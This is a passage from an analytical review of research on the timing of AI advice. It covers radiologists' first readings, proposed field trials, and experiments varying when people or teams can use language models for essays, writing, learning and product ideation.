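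### Who makes sure the first reading happens

Radiologists can look at an AI program's results first even when the program is approved as a second reader. Gleeson and colleagues warn that young radiologists on call may base their reports on the AI's results, although the AI isn't licensed for that use. They worry that doctors who train this way will later lack the knowledge to challenge the AI's mistakes.

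Some software can make professionals judge a case first by hiding its result until they have done so. Paige Prostate is a program for detecting prostate cancer, authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. According to TinyFish, a technology company, pathologists using it classify a slide as cancer, no cancer or undecided before they see the program's finding. TinyFish also says they had to enter this first classification in an electronic case-report form. Clinical studies use such forms to collect data, so this requirement may have applied only to the study behind the authorisation. A hospital that buys the program may not have to keep any record of the first reading.

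A record of whether clinicians followed the procedure matters because people skip steps even when somebody is watching. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians were paid for a one-hour session, saw a demonstration of the procedure and had a facilitator on hand. Six of the 43 physicians assigned to make their own assessment before seeing the AI's still departed from the procedure at least once. A radiologist with 40 scans left at the end of a shift has more reason to skip steps. If the software requires an answer before showing its own, the radiologist can type "normal" for every scan and see the AI's result before forming an opinion.

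Written cases also leave out the gathering of information, where the timing of advice could matter more. The physicians in the trial received the history, examination and test results all at once. In a clinic, doctors decide what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order, and an early recommendation could lead them to order the decisive test sooner or not at all. Experiments with written cases can't capture either effect, so they may underestimate both the harm and the benefit of early advice.

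In a hospital, late advice competes with other interruptions. TinyFish describes a study of 112 primary-care clinicians in which each additional alert during a visit lowered the odds of acceptance by 30%. In one hospital, a new records system increased interruptive drug alerts sixfold, and clinicians' acceptance of the most severe ones fell from 100% to 8.4%. An experiment with a few dozen cases and no other alerts can't reproduce the effect of competing alerts. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) notes that systems offering a second opinion tend to disappoint outside the laboratory.

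People may also react differently to late advice depending on whether it interrupts them. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* describes an experiment in which software checked pharmacists' identification of pills. The pharmacists' trust in the software changed most when it interrupted them to disagree, less when it showed its advice from the start, and least when it agreed afterwards without interrupting them. A doctor's trust in a system that advises late may therefore depend mostly on its objections, and a few mistaken ones early on could make the doctor dismiss the rest.

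### What a field trial would have to measure

A trial in working hospitals could have each radiologist switch between early and late display from week to week, in random order. The software would analyse every scan in advance and store its result, so that only the timing of display differed. It would also record how long the radiologist looked at the images before answering. A first reading of four seconds, or a run of identical answers, would suggest that the radiologist had not really assessed the scan before seeing the AI's result. The main analysis should still include those cases, because the effect of adopting late display depends partly on how often radiologists evade it.

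The researchers would need to know whether patients had cancer even when both the radiologist and the AI considered them healthy. Hospitals seldom investigate such patients further, so errors that the radiologist and the AI share go unnoticed, and a display that makes radiologists agree with the AI seems more accurate than it is. The researchers could follow patients for two years to see who develops cancer, and have a panel that can't see the AI's results reread a random sample of the scans judged normal.

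Cancers are so rare in screening that a trial relying on ordinary scans would have to be very large. Suppose late display raised sensitivity from 80% to 82%, the size of the gain in the lung-nodule studies. With different patients in each group, researchers would need about 6,000 cancers per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. In the screening trial that Ewals and colleagues cite, fewer than one result in 100 was a true positive, so each group would need almost 700,000 scans. A more practical trial could add scans with known diagnoses to the ordinary queue, as TinyFish recommends for checking whether human review works. Some of these scans would carry a wrong AI result. The radiologists would agree to this beforehand without knowing which scans had been added.

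On these scans, the researchers would compare how often radiologists accepted right and wrong advice under each display. They would also ask the radiologists to rate their confidence, because better calibration was half of Yin and colleagues' result.

The trial should count follow-up tests and days to diagnosis as well as time per scan, because a false finding can lead to another scan or a biopsy, and a slower reader makes other patients wait. Researchers could also ask patients whether they knew when the doctor had consulted the AI, because Schaffernak and colleagues found more trust in doctors who made their own assessment first, but studied only imagined consultations.

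Some effects would take years to appear. UCLA Health, reporting on guidance from its researchers, lists doctors' skills among the things to study, since long reliance on AI may erode them. Switching displays every week would hide this change because each doctor would use both. A second part of the trial would have to assign whole departments to one display for several years and test their radiologists every six months with the software turned off. It would need to report trainees' results separately, because trainees might never acquire the skills that senior radiologists could lose.

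## Does the same order suit open-ended work with generative AI?

A doctor making a diagnosis is usually looking for one right answer, and software can hide its own until the doctor has recorded one. A team designing a product has no single right answer to find, and it decides what to ask a conversational language model, which can help frame the problem, search for ideas, choose among them or write up the result. Showing AI help late therefore means giving the team late access to the model. However, people with early access might ask it only to explain a term, and people with late access might ask it to start the whole task again.

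Open-ended work has no right answer, so researchers can't calculate overreliance. Instead, they count arguments, ask experts for ratings or measure how closely people's text resembles the model's. An arrangement can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### A council decision in 10 or 30 minutes

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied when people had access to a language model and how long they had for the task. Their 393 online participants played members of a city council. A company that had contaminated the local water offered to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, including a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder. They had to write an essay explaining whether they would accept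 the offer.

Participants could ask a chatbot questions about the documents for the first third of their time, the last third, all of it or none of it. About half had 10 minutes and the rest had 30. In a pilot study without a time limit, people took 20 minutes on average.

Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of a source's trustworthiness. They lost a point for each fabrication, writing error or repeated argument. A language model graded them, and one of the researchers checked a sample of 100.

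| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Gain from extra time | Documents recalled (of 7), 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 | 2.23 |
| Continuous | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 | 2.03 |
| Late | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 | 2.99 |

The effect of chatbot access depended on the time available (p < 0.001 for the interaction). Zhi and colleagues say that access from the start helps people in a hurry and harms those with enough time, but the individual comparisons support only part of this. With 10 minutes, people with early or continuous access scored significantly higher than those with late access, but not significantly higher than those without the chatbot. With 30 minutes, none of the differences in essay scores was significant. More clearly, people who began alone gained three or four points from the extra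 20 minutes, while those who began with the chatbot gained about one.

People who started with the chatbot seem to have read less. With 30 minutes and continuous access, they opened an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for people without the chatbot, and later remembered significantly fewer documents. The chatbot's replies to them contained an average of 6.7 valid arguments, but their essays contained 4.4. Most said they had used it to check facts or summarise documents, not to make the decision. Process-oriented support depends on early help of this kind, so it could be harmful even if it contains no recommendation.

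With 30 minutes, late access did not raise the essay score, but it made the essays less one-sided. The researchers measured one-sidedness as the difference between the number of arguments for and against the offer. Judging by their averages, essays contained about 0.9 arguments for the less favoured side with late access, 0.5 with continuous access and 0.4 with early access or none. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added about two arguments in its favour after consulting the chatbot. They used the AI much as advocates of late advice intend, to challenge a view they already held.

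When people had 10 minutes for the task, those with late access got the AI with less than three and a half minutes left, and 38% of them reported making little or no use of it. Rushed participants in the alien-medicine puzzles could still use late advice because it came as a finished answer. In the essay task, people had to think of a question, read the reply and work it into their essay.

### Writing and learning

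Zhi and colleagues also arranged earlier research in a table by type of access and available time. It lists two experiments that varied when people could use a language model, one on creative writing and one on learning mathematics. Both gave people enough time, and the table shows late access as better in each. But these experiments measured different things from the council experiment.

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to list ideas supporting a health claim, such as that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use a language model from the start, and the other half had to save three ideas of their own first. The second group's ideas overlapped less with the model's, and they felt a stronger sense of authorship over what they had written (4.99 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.97). They also listed more ideas (5.6 compared with 3.9),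 though this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.063).

The smaller overlap partly follows from the design, because the late group had written at least three ideas before seeing any of the model's. The experiment is evidence that late access protects people's independence, but not that it improves their writing, because nobody rated the ideas for quality.

*Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) describes the mathematics experiment, in which 1,200 participants worked through practice problems with explanations from a language model. They learned most when they tried a problem before seeing the explanation, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of research on language models. Students practise to be able to solve later problems without help, so the effort of a first attempt is useful even if the attempt fails. Someone who only needs a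 good product concept by Friday may not have this reason to begin alone.

In *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence*, Qadir and Khan (2026) had 140 engineering students reason in groups before consulting AI. The students valued combining group work with AI, but their survey answers can't show how much they learned.

A newer experiment changed what the AI would do at each stage instead of withholding it completely. In *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), 398 people wrote an essay about the four-day working week. From the start, one group could use a chatbot designed to guide their thinking. They could switch to one that wrote text for them only after their draft contained a position and a supporting argument. Another group had an ordinary chatbot throughout.

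People with the guiding chatbot sent more messages (7.7 compared with 3.4), but less of their final text matched the AI's replies (27% compared with 47%). They spent about five minutes longer writing. They then spent about five minutes less on a second task, looking for errors in AI-written passages about the same sources, and their overall accuracy was similar.

Su and colleagues also tested whether requiring people to contribute mattered, or only the delay. A third group with the guiding chatbot could switch to the second chatbot at times copied from people in the first group, regardless of what they had written. Their essays matched the AI's replies about as little as the first group's (25%), but they took about three minutes longer to check the passages. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited this group later and a timer fault kept 14 of its 94 members from getting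 the second chatbot. Both groups had guidance as well as a delay, so the experiment can't show which of the two reduced copying. No one rated the quality of the essays.

### Product ideas from teams of three

In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 148 teams of three students at a Chinese university to different periods of access to the same language model. Each team had to combine two everyday objects, such as a refrigerator and a calendar, into one or more creative and feasible products or services. Experts then rated the finished work.

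The teams had 15 minutes to search for ideas, 15 to choose and develop the best ones, and 10 to review the result. Members sat apart and communicated by chat. Each could query the model privately, so teammates saw its replies only if someone shared them. Four raters with experience in innovation management or industrial design then scored every proposal without knowing which team it came from. Originality counted for 70% of the score, suitability for the task for 15%, and how fully the team had developed the proposal for 15%.

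| Access to the model | Average rating | Ideas written down before selection | Proposals submitted | Submitted text traceable to the search stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During search (early) | 4.88 | 19.8 | 2.9 | 71% |
| During search, with a warning | 4.71 | 13.6 | 2.2 | 51% |
| Throughout | 4.87 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 32% |
| During selection (late) | 4.52 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 5% |
| None | 4.39 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 22% |

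Teams with early access scored 0.356 points higher than teams with late access (about 0.6 standard deviations; 95% interval 0.064 to 0.648), although both had the model for 15 minutes and sent it about the same number of queries. Teams with late access did not score significantly higher than teams with no access. Teams with continuous access did as well as teams with early access, so having the model during selection did not hurt teams that had also used it to search.

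The raters agreed only modestly, but the early–late difference remained when the researchers left out any one rater. The difference also remained significant after the planned correction for eight comparisons (p = 0.048), but not after two stricter corrections (p = 0.086 and 0.107).

The warning told teams that the AI's output might be inaccurate or incomplete and encouraged them to discuss it. It reduced the share of submitted sentences that closely matched the model's output from 65% to 47%, without significantly changing the ratings.

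### How ideas passed through selection

Huang and colleagues attribute the result to how teams selected ideas. During the search, a team weighs each new idea against the others for a place in the submission. If an idea arrives after the team has chosen, it faces little competition because the team would rather spend its remaining time developing proposals than comparing them.

If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and the team always recognises the best, the best two of four ideas are on average 0.66 standard deviations better than a typical idea, and the best two of 20 are 1.64 better. If a team keeps the best two of four and then adds two new ideas without comparing them, the average of the four falls to 0.33. The team also has less time to develop each proposal. The researchers estimate that choosing from 20 ideas instead of four would raise the rating by 0.46 points, close to the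 0.49-point difference between early access and no access.

The teams' records fit much of this account. Late-access teams began selection with about four ideas, as did teams without AI. The late-access teams then used 29% of their queries to ask for new ideas, compared with 11% for teams with continuous access during the same 15 minutes. The model had the same instructions for both groups at that stage, so the difference came from whether the teams had used it before.

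Only 11% of the ideas that late-access teams had written down reappeared in their submissions, compared with 32% for teams without AI. The radiologists, by contrast, hardly changed their answers after seeing the AI's. A team can replace a rough idea with a finished paragraph without anyone having been wrong, whereas a radiologist who drops a diagnosis has to admit a mistake.

The explanation has gaps, however. The experts rated proposals that survived from the search stage no higher than those that began later, though the surviving proposals should have been better if teams had chosen well from their early ideas. Late-access teams also scored no worse than teams without AI, despite replacing most of what they had chosen from. The disadvantage of late access therefore seems to be that teams miss the larger pool, not that they lose good ideas. But the researchers did not vary the size of the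 pool separately, so they can't be sure that it produced the higher ratings.

The model's instructions are another possible cause. The model was instructed to provide as many ideas as possible during the search stage and to refine and evaluate during selection, so early-access and late-access teams differed in their assistant's instructions as well as in timing. Teams also knew that the number of proposals would count a little toward their score, which gave late-access teams a reason to keep adding them.

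The assessment of late access also depends on whether teams are judged by their average proposal or their best one. A company that will make only one product may care more about the best. Teams' best proposals scored 0.43 points higher with late access than with no access (p = 0.001). They scored another 0.22 points higher with early access, though that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.055). When ten language models scored the same proposals, their scores showed a benefit from having AI but no advantage from having it early.

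### Is early help an early recommendation?

A team given a list of 20 product ideas still has to compare them and choose, so the list is not a recommendation. In FOR-DEC, the model would help with the options and the team would weigh the risks and benefits itself, so this use can fit process-oriented support. Finding good options may be the hard part for a team inventing a product, whereas pilots can already see theirs on a map.

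But teams with early access wrote down only 1.3 ideas of their own, compared with 3.9 for teams without AI. Much of their work was judging and developing the AI's ideas. This is close to the reviewer's role that Zhang wants people to avoid, but experts still preferred the results. A long list may be safer than one marked airport because it gives people something to compare. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't test showing teams only one suggestion early. Teams could also ask the model which idea was best, and in 4.5% of early-access queries they asked it to evaluate or choose.

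Whichever reading is right, the result counts against a general rule of keeping AI out until the end. Late access brought no detectable gain in the product teams' average rating or the council members' essay scores. Early access was clearly better than working alone for the product teams, but council members who had 30 minutes tended to do worse with early access than alone.

That difference may come from the material. The council members had everything they needed in seven documents, and a summary could tempt them to skip the reading that a good essay depended on. The product teams had no documents to study, so the model's ideas added to what they had. Time may matter too. If 15 minutes was too short for three strangers to invent many products, the teams' result resembles that of the council members who were in a hurry.

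Huang and colleagues argue that whether AI arrives before or after selection explains these results better than how much time has passed. They note that both groups in the experiment by Qin and colleagues received the model before any selection, so the overlap with its ideas was a separate problem. They also cite *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, by Jinghui Hou and colleagues, in which AI improved design work at the idea stage but slowed experts carrying out a design. The news site InnovationMap reports that nearly all the designers who used AI at the idea stage produced more creative work. The study supports early help with ideas, but it doesn't directly test the importance of selection, because carrying out a design is different from choosing one.

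Huang and colleagues propose separating the two explanations by moving the point of selection. Some teams would choose early in the session and others late, and each team would have access to the model either before or after choosing. If selection matters, ideas should help most when they arrive before it, whether it happens early or late. The experiment would show when options should arrive, but not whether a list of options and a recommendation have different effects.

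Testing that would require giving help at the same moment, before selection, and varying only the kind of help. Some teams would see 20 unranked ideas, some the same 20 with one marked as best, and some only the marked idea. Others would get questions about the problem or no help. If teams with the unranked list did best, that would support giving help early and the recommendation late. If teams shown only the marked idea did as well, the advantage would come from having the AI's work early, and the case for holding back a recommendation in creative work would be weaker.

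Half the teams in each group would also see a recommendation after making their own choice, and would have to compare it with that choice before using it. This would test whether late advice helps a team that already has a good set of options. The study would need about 40 teams per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between early and late access, and about 160 per group for a difference half as large. Repeating the comparison with the council documents would test whether an unranked list of arguments widens people's thinking or just replaces their reading.
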